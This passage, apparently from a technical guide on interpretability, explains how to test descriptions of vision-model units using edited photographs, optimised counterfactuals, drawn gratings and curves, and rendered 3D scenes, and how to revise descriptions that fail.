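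The editor also sometimes returned a picture with a different resolution, and when they edited more images, they found that this could artificially lower activations. Classifiers scale and crop their inputs, so a change in size or shape may enlarge the object, blur it or push it out of the crop. Scaling each edit back to the original size before the network's preprocessing avoids this, and asking the editor to return an image unchanged would reveal the problem.

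Inversion runs a diffusion model backwards to look for the noise from which the model would regenerate a given photograph. The model then starts from that noise with a changed prompt, for example "a street" instead of "a street with a bus". The noise preserves the parts of the picture that the prompt doesn't determine.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) compares two inversion methods. DDIM inversion traces the picture back to a single noise image. Small errors accumulate over the steps, so the regenerated picture is smoother than the original and lacks fine detail, which is a serious problem if the unit responds to texture. Edit-friendly DDPM inversion also stores the noise the model needs at each step to reproduce the next step's image. By construction, it returns the original picture exactly if the prompt is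 unchanged.

When an inversion method reconstructs the image exactly, a control pass with an unchanged prompt will show no loss, however much the method disturbs the picture once the prompt changes, so only a control that changes something unrelated to the concept is informative.

Pasting a concept into a photograph needs no generative model and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. But even the random patches that Hesse and colleagues pasted in lowered activations slightly, so a pasted concept has to be compared with a pasted patch of something else.

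### Removal, insertion and failed insertions

If a photograph activates the unit, removing a concept from it tests whether the concept is necessary there. If a photograph doesn't activate the unit, adding the concept while keeping the rest of the scene fixed tests whether it is sufficient there. The two tests can give different results. For a unit that responds to grass near animals, removing the grass lowers the activation, but adding grass to a photograph of a car park has no effect. A successful insertion shows sufficiency in only one context, so it should be repeated in several.

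When an insertion fails, the description may be wrong or the inserted object may be unsuitable. Often the object is too small, since averaging over the activation map favours large objects. If a wheel covering twelve positions of the map gives an activation of 2.4, a distant wheel covering one position gives only 0.2, which is easy to mistake for no response.

The position and angle of an added object also matter. An object added near the edge of a wide photograph can disappear when the network crops its input to a square. The unit may also respond to wheels only when they are near the ground or seen from the side, in which case it may not respond to one the editor has added to a wall, facing the camera.

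The researcher can separate these cases by taking a photograph from the removal test and putting the wheels back. If the activation returns to about 6.6, the editor can draw a wheel that the unit responds to, and a failure in other images is more likely to come from the context. If it stays near 2.0, the insertions provide little evidence about the description. The researcher can then try several sizes and positions, taken from photographs in which wheels activate the unit, and check the activation map at the new object's location.

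### Edits to the camera images of a self-driving model

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used image edits to find which features of a driving model respond to things such as red lights. The model takes one frame from a front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion and the intended route (left, right or straight). It combines these into a list of 384 numbers, proposes 50 paths and picks one. A sparse autoencoder represents the list as 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at a time.

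These features depend heavily on inputs other than the picture. Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 camera frames with every combination of three routes and two motion histories. The picture alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the route and the motion history. Two frames from different drives would therefore differ in many features for reasons unrelated to what the camera shows, so an edit test has to keep the route and motion history fixed.

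Their pipeline had five steps:

1. An object detector, YOLO, listed the objects in the frame and where they were.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, received the list and the frame and proposed at most one edit, such as adding a pedestrian where it found a crosswalk.
3. A program checked the proposal against a fixed list of ten edits to traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians, and discarded anything else.
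4. An instruction-based editor, FireRed-Image-Edit, made the change.
5. The driving model ran again on the edited frame with the same motion history and route. The change in each feature is its activation on the edited frame minus its activation on the original, divided by the feature's standard deviation over the validation frames.

Out of 1,000 frames, 615 received an edit. The vision-language model proposed no usable edit for the other 385, including 21 for which its proposal was invalid. The main analysis used 193 edits that turned green lights red, 95 that turned red lights green, 145 that added pedestrians and 46 that added stop signs.

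In one published pair of images, turning a green light red strongly shifted a small set of features and changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shifted different features and shortened the path. These are selected examples, but only the image changed within each pair, which supports the reading that the edit caused the changes in features and path.

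Gagvani and colleagues then asked whether the features that respond to a stop-inducing edit also make the car brake. They raised each feature artificially, measured the change in braking and compared it with the feature's response to the edits. The direction matched in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit predicts about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. It would take about 130 independent points to distinguish that correlation from zero at the usual 5% level. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as positive but moderate, though "weak" would be fairer, and say that some features that respond to the edits do not have a clear corresponding effect on braking.

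The checks on the edits were light. The fixed list ruled out strange requests, and the researchers tuned the editor's instructions to limit unrelated changes. The paper shows three failures. In one, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it put a pedestrian on a pavement away from the car's path, a failed insertion of the kind described above. In the third, a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the car's path. The paper gives no count of such failures and reports no control edits, though it warns that imperfect edits may confound the results.

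The missing controls matter because a feature that responds to the editing itself would appear in every comparison. A sparse autoencoder makes this worse because at most 24 features are active at once, so a slight disturbance can push a feature out of the active set, setting its activation to zero even if nothing relevant to it has changed.

The existing data can partly correct for this, because some frames were edited from green to red and others from red to green. A feature that responds to red lights should rise in the first set and fall in the second, while a feature that responds to editing should change in the same direction in both. Suppose a feature rises by 0.9 when lights turn red and by 0.3 when they turn green. Half the difference, 0.3, estimates its response to the light, and half the sum, 0.6, estimates its response to editing. These estimates assume that both edits disturb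 the frame equally.

### Leakage

An edit leaks when it alters more than the concept. Deleting the parked cars is an obvious example. Slight changes in colour or sharpness across the whole picture are harder to notice and may affect a unit as much. Control edits measure the average effect of leakage, but someone has to compare the original and edited pictures to find out whether a particular edit removed a kerb that the unit responds to along with the wheels.

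The simplest tool is a difference map, which shows how much each pixel changed between the original and the edit. After a clean wheel removal, the map is bright at the wheels and dark elsewhere. Averaging the change inside and outside a mask quantifies this. Suppose the mask covers 8% of the picture and pixels inside it change by 60 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. If pixels outside change by 2 on average, 72% of the total change lies inside the mask, compared with only 39% if they change by 8.

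*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automates such a check for edits made with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, which it uses to test vision-language models. A detector finds the object named in the edit, and a segmentation model outlines it. The outline comes from the original picture for removals and modifications, and from the edited one for additions, since an added object exists only there. An edit passes only if the picture changes enough inside the outline and little outside it.

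The program aligns the two pictures before comparing them, because editors often shift or stretch a scene by a few pixels, and every sharp edge would then show up as a difference. The unit still receives the unaligned picture, though, and may respond to the shift if it is sensitive to position, so the control edits remain necessary.

Pixel differences are also a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. A slight change in exposure alters every pixel but may not affect the unit, while deleting a licence plate alters very few pixels. An image model such as CLIP, which is less sensitive to exact pixel values, can provide a second comparison of the regions outside the mask. Cropping or blanking out the edited region in both images keeps the intended change out of this comparison.

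A third check is to give both pictures to a vision-language model and ask it to list every difference, without telling it what the edit was supposed to be. If it lists a missing bicycle as well as missing wheels, the edit removed more than the wheels. This check is good at catching added or deleted objects but bad at catching changes in texture. The model should come from a different family than the editor, for the same reasons that a model checking generated images should come from a different family than the generator.

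All three checks measure how much the picture changed. To measure how much the leak changed the activation, the researcher can copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask and run the unit again. Suppose the activation is 2.0 for the full edit and 4.1 with the original surroundings restored. Then about 2.1 of the drop came from changes outside the wheels. Some of those changes may be legitimate, such as a removed shadow, and the copied pixels may leave a visible seam, so it is worth looking at the pictures before discarding the edit.

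### Counterfactuals optimised to change the output

In every edit so far, a person or a program chose the change from a description and then measured the response. An older line of work reverses this order. It searches for the smallest change to a picture that alters the model's output, and people then look at what changed. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) write the search for a picture x that a classifier f scores above zero as

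x̃ = arg min d(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

where d is a distance between pictures and M is the set of realistic pictures, which a generative model approximates. Without the last condition, the search usually finds an adversarial example, a faint noise pattern that flips the output and shows nothing a person could name. For a hidden unit, the condition f(x̃) < 0 would become "the activation falls below a chosen value".

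A search for counterfactuals can find both intended and unintended features that a classifier uses. Researchers pasted a copyright tag into the bottom right corner of every portrait in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and made the tag bolder in most pictures of smiling people. A network trained on these pictures to recognise smiles learned to use the tag. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows two optimised counterfactuals that turn "not smiling" into "smiling", each with a difference map. One changes the mouth into a smile, while the other makes the tag bolder and leaves the mouth as it was.

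An edit based on the description "smiling mouth" would not have revealed the watermark cue. Turning a straight mouth into a smile may well raise the output, since the network can use both cues, so the description would pass the test. Nobody would think of editing the watermark unless they already suspected it mattered. The optimised search doesn't depend on such a suspicion, because it follows whatever raises the output.

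Like activation maximisation, the search for an optimised counterfactual can't confirm a description, because it continues until the output changes. Hesse and colleagues treat both methods as interventions on the input. Activation maximisation looks for an input that maximises a unit, while the counterfactual search looks for a minimal change that leads to a different prediction. If an edit chosen from a description leaves the activation unchanged, that result tells us about the description, whereas the same result from an optimised counterfactual means only that the search failed.

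The two therefore work best in sequence, with the counterfactual suggesting a hypothesis and a separate picture testing it. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which presents the search method ACE, found that its counterfactuals for another smile classifier often had high cheekbones and red cheeks. High cheekbones then fooled the classifier in a test on a person who was not smiling.

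### Criteria for optimised counterfactuals

Judging a counterfactual by how little it changes the picture gives adversarial noise a high score. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues propose several other measures, starting from the "flip rate", the share of pictures for which the search changes the classifier's decision.

To detect adversarial changes, they train a second network to imitate the first and check how often the decision flips there too. To measure how focused a change is, they use a network that rates each portrait on 40 attributes, such as hair colour, and compute

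sparsity = 1 − average |Δ| / largest |Δ|

where Δ is the change in each attribute and the average leaves out the largest. If smiling changes by 0.8 and every other attribute by 0.1, sparsity is 0.875. If the others change by 0.55 on average, it drops to about 0.31. They also generate two counterfactuals for each picture and measure how different the two are, since a model may rely on several cues. They call this last criterion "sufficiency", which has nothing to do with sufficiency tests of a description.

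Finally, they test whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier, using a procedure from *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025). A person, or a trusted model in their place, decides whether each counterfactual changed the relevant feature. For example, a portrait with a bolder watermark and an unchanged mouth goes back into the training set labelled "not smiling". They then retrain the classifier. The "gain" is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes, measured on pictures without the misleading correlation.

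The table gives the results, in percentages, for the ResNet-18 smile classifier with the copyright tag. SCE is the method that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues developed.

| Method | Decision flips | Flip carries over to the second network | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
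| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 69.6 |

DiME does well if one counts only flips, but seven in eight of them fail on the second network, and its pictures barely help to repair the classifier. SCE leads in every column, but its own developers set the criteria, and the test on an imitating network probably favors it because its search already uses a smoothed imitation of the classifier. Its gain is harder to attribute to these advantages, because it depends on accuracy on separate photographs. On the same portraits without the tag, ACE's flips carried over slightly more often than SCE's (98.0% against 92.6%).

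By 2026, Bender, Kunz and colleagues had become more cautious about these scores, calling them "necessary but not sufficient". An edit that means nothing to a person can still transfer between all the networks that compute the scores. On a classifier of blond hair, 96.5% of SCE's attempts produced flips that transferred, compared with 58.9% for their newer method, DiDAE. But SCE often produced these flips by painting masks and textures on faces, and its gain was 23.4, compared with 35.5 for DiDAE. The researchers now look at the gain first, then at randomly drawn examples, and at the scores last. The SCE result comes from a single run, while DiDAE's is the average of four.

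DiDAE also brings optimised counterfactuals closer to tests of single features. It sets one sparse-autoencoder feature in a photograph's representation to the highest or lowest value found in a validation set, then renders the result with a generator. An edit counts only if the rendered image changes the real classifier's decision and re-encoding that image shows that the feature moved in the requested direction.

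This second encoding changes the results considerably. The researchers had planted a shortcut, jets of water, in a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. The feature for water jets had 444 predicted flips, of which 109 occurred on the rendered pictures and 92 passed the check. A feature that CLIP-Dissect had labelled "hertfordshire" came second to it in predicted flips, with 309, but only 4 of those passed.

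The rendered pairs also showed when a feature's label was misleading. In a classifier of railway cars, the feature labelled "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track, and its edits often left no car in the picture. These edits recomposed the entire scene, so they leak badly by any of the checks above. Re-encoding doesn't catch this because it confirms only that the intended feature changed, not whether anything else did.

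## Measuring tuning with rendered scenes and drawn stimuli

An edited photograph can show that wheels matter to a unit, but it can't easily show whether the unit responds more to wheels 40 pixels wide than to wheels 80 pixels wide. To test descriptions such as "vertical lines", "curves facing up", "three or more objects" or "faces lit from the left", a researcher has to set an angle, size, light or count to a known value. Prompts can't do that reliably, so Lad and colleagues had to rotate their generated images afterwards. A program that draws shapes or renders a three-dimensional scene sets each value exactly. The images look less like photographs, but that matters less for a description of an angle than for a description of how rust looks.

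Such a measurement produces a tuning curve, which plots the unit's activation against one property of the stimulus. In the usual interpretation, given in *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a peak means the unit is selective for that value, as with the cat cells that fired only for a narrow range of edge angles, and a flat curve means the unit is invariant to the property. A flat curve near zero doesn't show invariance, because a unit that doesn't respond to the stimuli at all also produces one.

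### A unit described as "curves facing up"

Suppose a captioning model has described a unit as "curves facing up". A researcher could test this as follows:

1. Decide what the words mean. "Facing up" could mean a bowl or an arch. Here it means a bowl, a curve that opens at the top.
2. Write down which results would refute the description. For example, the peak lies more than 30° from "up", curves facing down activate the unit at least half as much, or a straight edge activates it more than any curve does.
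3. Draw a light shape on a dark background whose edge forms an arc with a radius of 40 pixels. Turn it in steps of 15°, and keep its position, size and brightness constant.
4. Run the unit on the 24 images and plot the activations.
5. Repeat the sweep with other radii, positions and colours.

The table gives invented results for four units that could all have received this description. Tilting the curve left or right gave the same activation, so the table lists only one side.

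| What the unit responds to | Up | 45° off | Sideways | 135° off | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves facing up | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Curves in any direction | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal edges | 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Horizontal edges with the light side above | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A sufficiency test with generated images of upward curves measures little more than the "up" column, so all four units would pass it. The sweep refutes the description for the second and third units, since curves facing down activate them as much as curves facing up. It can't separate the first unit from the last. Changing the radius does:

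| What the unit responds to | 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 80 pixels | 160 pixels | Straight edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves facing up | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Horizontal edges with the light side above | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.4 |

The edge unit responds more strongly to flatter curves, which refutes the description "curves". Drawing a dark shape on a light background would also have exposed the error, because the light side would then lie below the edge.

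Invariance here can mean that the activation stays the same at every radius, or only that it always peaks at "up" while its strength changes. The description requires only the second, so the researcher should repeat the whole sweep of directions at each radius, not just the image that produced the strongest activation. Using every combination of four radii, five positions and two contrasts increases the number of images from 24 to 960, which a program can draw in seconds.

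The other properties can't always stay constant. Suppose a researcher is testing the description that a unit responds to larger numbers of objects. Adding discs of equal size also adds light area, and shrinking the discs to keep the area constant changes their size. The researcher can draw both series, and the activation of a unit that responds to number should rise in both. When size varies and the unit is an averaged channel, the researcher should again record the map's maximum as well as its average.

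### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on ten real neurons in a middle layer (3b) of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They drew curves of varying direction and radius and plotted the activation of one neuron, 3b:379, as a coloured grid. The drawings activated it up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling the shape made little difference.

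The neuron responded to tightly curved arcs over a wider range of directions than to flat ones, because tight arcs are closer to a full circle, which contains every direction of curve. The grid also had thin streaks where a barely visible change in direction or radius moved the activation by several standard deviations. A sweep with one drawing per step can hit or miss such a streak by chance. Averaging over several copies of each drawing, shifted by a pixel or two, reduces this risk.

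Because the neuron responded to curves of so many radii, it might have responded to any shape with the right direction. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew angles, two straight lines that meet at a corner. The neuron responded when either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. As they rounded the corner, the strongest response rose with each step. This is good evidence that the neuron prefers curves to angles, although, as they note, nobody can draw every possible shape.

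To compare the whole family, they introduced radial tuning curves. The direction of the curve is the angle around a circle, and the activation is the distance from the centre, so each neuron's responses form a petal. The petals of the 3b neurons cover most of the circle, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to two different directions help fill the gaps. Curve neurons in the two preceding layers also have a weaker second petal, 180° from the main one.

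Results from drawings are of little use if the neurons behave differently on photographs. Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activated the neurons, and each neuron had a bell-shaped response around its preferred direction. One of them then sampled over 800 images for 3b:379, with equal numbers from each range of activation. Without seeing the activations, he sorted the images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves more than 45° off. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Images with the highest activations showed curves, and opposing curves had the lowest activations.

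The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Weak and silent cases are so much more common than strong ones that they include most of the images that would be labeled as curves. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each range of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of that output.

They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. To support this, they visualised the features in the layer below that had caused the response, which often revealed faint curves the labeller had missed. But these pictures come from the network's own curve-related features, so they may look like curves even when a person would see none in the photograph. A second labeller would have been a better check. The hand labelling also covers only one of the ten neurons.

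Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, shows why drawings alone aren't enough. In a test with drawn curves, it appears to detect upward curves, with unexplained responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues consider it a detector of tilted circles. "Curves facing up" would fit much of the drawn-curve test, but the two extra peaks were a clue that this description was wrong.

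### Newer units and sparse-autoencoder features

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used the same drawn curves to test features learned by sparse autoencoders trained on the network's early layers. Some of these features matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to directions between the ones those neurons prefer. One neuron that responds to two directions split mainly into three features, one for each direction and one for both. When Gorton made the autoencoder sparser, the maximum activation of the combined feature fell and those of the other two rose, which suggests that the combined feature was partly a product of the training settings.

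Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single features with blocks, which are groups of up to 16 directions that switch on together. The size of a block's output shows how strongly its concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variant it is. One block responded to drawn curves in every direction, whereas it took many of Gorton's features to cover them all. Components of the block's output that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn of the curve accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The second component has the same value for a curve and its upside-down copy, which Fel and colleagues use to explain why some curve neurons respond to both. Describing this block as "curves facing up" would be wrong, and "curves" would leave out that it also encodes their direction.

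Orientation is the property that researchers have measured most systematically. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested vision transformers with gratings, patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges:

G = c · cos(2πf·x′ + φ) · exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²)

Here x′ and y′ are the image coordinates after rotation by the orientation θ, f is the number of stripes per image, φ shifts the stripes sideways, σ sets the size of the patch and c its contrast. With 36 orientations, five values of f and four of φ, this makes 720 images. For each unit, Mohan and colleagues combined the four shifts into one value, chose the f at which the unit was most selective, and computed

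selectivity = |Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

where r(θ) is the response after subtracting the unit's lowest response. Each response acts as an arrow whose length is r(θ) and whose angle is 2θ. If all the arrows point the same way, the index is 1, and if they cancel out, it is 0. The angle is doubled because stripes look the same after half a turn. For curves, which don't, the arrows should use θ itself. The eight directions of the upward-curve unit in the first table, in steps of 45°, then give an index of 0.86.

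To find out how often chance produces a high index, they shuffled the orientation labels many times. Choosing the best of five stripe widths raises the index by itself, so they chose the best width again for each shuffle. They counted a unit as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave an index at least as high as the unit's own. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to each selective unit and measured its half-width at half height, ½ · arccos(1 − ln 2/κ), where κ is the sharpness of the curve. A κ of 2 gives a half-width of about 25°. Most models had average half-widths between 15° and 40°, which is similar to the range in the primary visual cortex.

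The index ignores how strongly the unit responds, which is a weakness when testing descriptions. If the upward-curve unit's activations were a hundred times smaller and had a constant 5.0 added to them, its index would still be 0.86. The shuffle test also ignores response strength, so a unit whose activation varies by 1% can count as selective. A researcher should therefore report the difference between the highest and lowest points of the tuning curve, in standard deviations of the unit's activations on photographs.

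*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) handles the other properties differently when it tests the 108 output units of image encoders in models of the mouse visual cortex. It averages each unit's responses over stripe width and shift to obtain the orientation curve, then measures the effect of shift and contrast at the unit's preferred orientation and stripe width. Averaging doesn't bias the curve toward selectivity, but it can flatten the curve of a unit that responds to only one stripe width.

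Drawings can also test position and more complex shapes. *Beyond topography* (2025) shows convolutional networks a wedge at 36 angles and rings of 13 radii to find which part of the image each unit responds to. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested single units as they would test cells in a brain, and found many that preferred a particular curvature of a shape's outline wherever the shape appeared. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. These neurons often fire at the edges of objects in photographs, so they could easily be mislabeled as detecting "object boundaries". Patterns without any object can show that the change in detail is enough to activate them.

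### Rendered scenes

Drawings can't test descriptions such as "mugs seen from above" or "objects lit from the left". To test these, a researcher can place a three-dimensional model of a mug in a virtual scene and move the camera or the lamp.

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, built a tool that renders test scenes with Blender, a free 3D program. Users choose objects and surroundings and set the pose, distance, background, texture, camera effects or time of day, alone or in combination. The tool then runs a model on the scenes and logs the results. They tested a ResNet-18 on 3D models of 16 kinds of object. Replacing an object's texture with an animal skin lowered accuracy by 90 to 95% on images that the network had classified correctly, and the network tended to predict a class that matched the texture.

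Leclerc and colleagues ran another experiment that resembles a test of a neuron description. The network recognised a mug less often when its inside was visible, and they suspected that it relied on seeing coffee there. They rendered the mug from fixed viewpoints with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee in it. The predicted class stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and the network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. One person went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

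*PUG* (Bordes et al., 2023) uses the Unreal Engine, which film and game studios use, to make more realistic images. One of its datasets has 215,040 images, covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles. Since the same elephant appears in front of every background, if a model fails on it in a museum but not on a road, the background must be the cause. Rendering an image takes about a second on one graphics processor.

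Another PUG dataset varies one property at a time for 151 ImageNet classes. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers, in percentages.

| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | Pose (turning) | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |

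Changes in light lowered accuracy the most. But accuracy was low for every property, and without accuracy figures for the same objects in a neutral setting, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the property rather than the rendered look.

Bordes and colleagues also measured how a model's whole representation of an image moves when one property changes. Replacing one background with another moved the representations of different animals in similar directions (average cosine similarity of 0.78 over nine models), but changing the animal's size did not (0.06). A unit that reads from such a representation would probably respond to size differently for a cat and a penguin, so a researcher should measure size tuning on several objects.

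The 3DB and PUG experiments measure class predictions and whole representations. They don't report tuning curves for hidden units, although one could run images from either tool through any unit.

More recently, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects while moving a virtual sun around and above them, and looked for blocks in the vision model DINOv3 that followed the light. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and its response matched the true brightness at every height of the sun. Another tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both responded to every object, so they don't depend on what the object is. But Fel and colleagues chose these blocks because they followed the light in the same renders, so the result needs to be repeated with new objects.

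In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) deformed a virtual surface until its image strongly activated a model of a neuron in macaque area V4, then rotated the surface or moved the lamp. One model neuron tolerated moderate rotations but preferred light from near the front, slightly above and to the right. Since the curved shape was visible under almost every lamp position, "curved surface" would be an incomplete description of what this neuron responds to.

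Moving a lamp changes an object's overall brightness as well as its shading. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) controls for this. Its rendered stimuli keep the object, camera and material fixed and change only the direction of the light. It compares them with flat shapes that have the same outline and average brightness, filled with plain grey, noise or random blobs. A unit that responds as much to the flat shapes as to the rendered objects doesn't respond to the shading.

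### When the stimuli are too unlike photographs

A drawn or rendered image may fail to activate a unit even when the unit's description is right. Elumalai and colleagues optimised untextured surfaces on a plain grey background, and these activated the model neurons less than images optimised pixel by pixel, which contain texture. A unit that responds to round, furry things may not respond to a smooth grey ball. A unit may also respond more strongly to a drawing than to the same shape in a photograph. A drawn curve that produces an activation 24 standard deviations above the average is much cleaner than most curves in photographs. In a sparse autoencoder that allows only a fixed number of features to be active, a blank background also removes most of the competition, so a feature may activate for a drawing but never for the same shape in a busy street.

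Plain backgrounds don't affect all objects equally. Leclerc and colleagues rendered their objects on white in easy poses, and the ResNet-18 recognised the baseball in 100% of the images and the mug in 13.4%. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, its accuracy was 66% for baseballs and 42% for mugs. They used one 3D model per class, so an unusual mug could explain part of the result. Against 408 realistic backgrounds, the network recognised the mug most often in front of skies and fields and least often in cluttered indoor scenes.

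One check is to render the mug at each angle in front of, say, 20 photographs, with lighting that fits each scene, and subtract the activation for an unrelated object in the same place. If the tuning curve keeps its peak in most photographs, the grey background wasn't responsible for it.

Comparing the curve with ordinary photographs is a stronger check, because nothing in them is artificial. Several people label the direction of the main curve in each photograph without seeing the activations, and the researcher then averages the activations for each direction. This reverses the procedure of Cammarata and colleagues, who grouped images by activation and then labelled them. Their version shows what the unit's strong responses have in common, while grouping by direction gives a tuning curve to lay over the drawn one. Here are invented results for the unit that responds to curves facing up:

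| Images | Up | 45° off | Sideways | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Photographs | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The photographs give a lower peak response and a higher minimum than the drawings, as expected when the curves are small and partly hidden and the picture contains other things. After subtracting the value for "down" and dividing by the peak, the response at 45° is 39% for drawings and 38% for photographs. The two tuning curves have the same shape, so the drawings showed the unit's preference correctly but overstated its strength. If the photographs had given about 0.5 in every direction, the description would apply only to drawings.

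When a property is hard to judge from existing photographs, the researcher can take new ones. Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered scenes with real objects in a real room and matched the camera position with a phone app. For each object, they chose five scenes that the network had classified correctly and five that it hadn't. The network was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, probably because reflections are hard to reproduce. The comparison measured only whether the network's answers were correct, so a unit's activation could still differ between a render and its photograph. With a turntable and a tripod, a researcher could repeat the comparison for a unit described as "mugs seen from above".

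### Which images suit which description

| Images | Descriptions they suit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn | Lines, edges, curves, stripes, plain colours, numbers of simple shapes | Later units may stay silent or respond to something they rarely meet |
| Rendered | Pose, size, position and lighting of a particular object | Plastic-looking surfaces; one model may not represent its class |
| Generated | Kinds of objects, scenes, materials and styles | Wrong angles, counts and arrangements |

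Many descriptions need more than one kind of test image. For "red mugs seen from above", generated images can show whether bowls and glasses also activate the unit, since a generator can make hundreds of different ones. A renderer can then turn a mug from a side view to a top view in steps of 10° and change its colour from red to blue at constant brightness. If the unit responds to mugs of any colour seen from above, the description should drop "red".

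## Finding what a description misses and revising it

Most descriptions partly pass their tests. Some of the images activate the unit and others don't, and the pattern suggests how to revise the description.

| Pattern of results | Revision | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Only some images of the concept activate the unit, and those images share a feature | Narrow the description to that feature | The same feature in other objects |
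| Things outside the description activate the unit as much as the concept does | Broaden it to what they have in common | Other things with the same property |
| Two unrelated concepts activate the unit, and nothing they share does | Split it into a list | Each item, with its own images |
| No concept activates the unit much more than comparison images do, although the images show it | Leave the unit undescribed | Drawn or rendered images |

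One set of results can require two of these changes at once. Suppose a unit described as "dog" has an activation of 5 on generated images of long-haired dogs and 0.6 on those of short-haired dogs. "Long-haired dog" fits these results, but so does "long fur". If images of a yak and a shaggy rug also give about 5, the new description has to exclude short-haired dogs while including yaks and shaggy rugs.

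A broader term should be tested on the other things it covers. "Vehicle" covers boats as well as buses, trucks and bicycles, so it is too broad if a boat does not activate the unit. Before splitting a description into two concepts, the researcher should look for a feature they share. Dog faces and cupcakes, for example, can both show small dark spots on a pale round shape. If a bun with three raisins also activates the unit, one description may be enough.

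Leaving a unit undescribed is a useful result, because people will rely on a wrong description. A revised description fits the images that prompted the revision, so testing it requires new images. Two methods from 2026 include such tests in their search for a description.

### A language model that learns from scores

*LINE* keeps a scoreboard for each unit, listing concepts and how strongly images of them activated the unit. The search runs as follows:

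1. LINE measures the unit's activation on 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The five class names with the highest activation go on the scoreboard, together with five random ones.
2. Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of each concept, with varying camera angle and lighting. The score is the average activation on these five images.
3. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes one new concept of one to three words. Its instructions are to generalise or combine the highest-scoring concepts. One example in the prompt goes from a soccer ball, a ladybug, dice and a dalmatian to "polka dots".
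4. LINE generates images of the new concept, scores them and adds the result to the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds of steps 3 and 4, the language model receives the three best concepts and proposes a summary. LINE scores the summary as well and returns the concept with the highest score.

The search stops after a fixed number of rounds, whatever the scores are. The language model receives only words and numbers, so it can't distinguish a wrong concept from one that the generator rendered badly.

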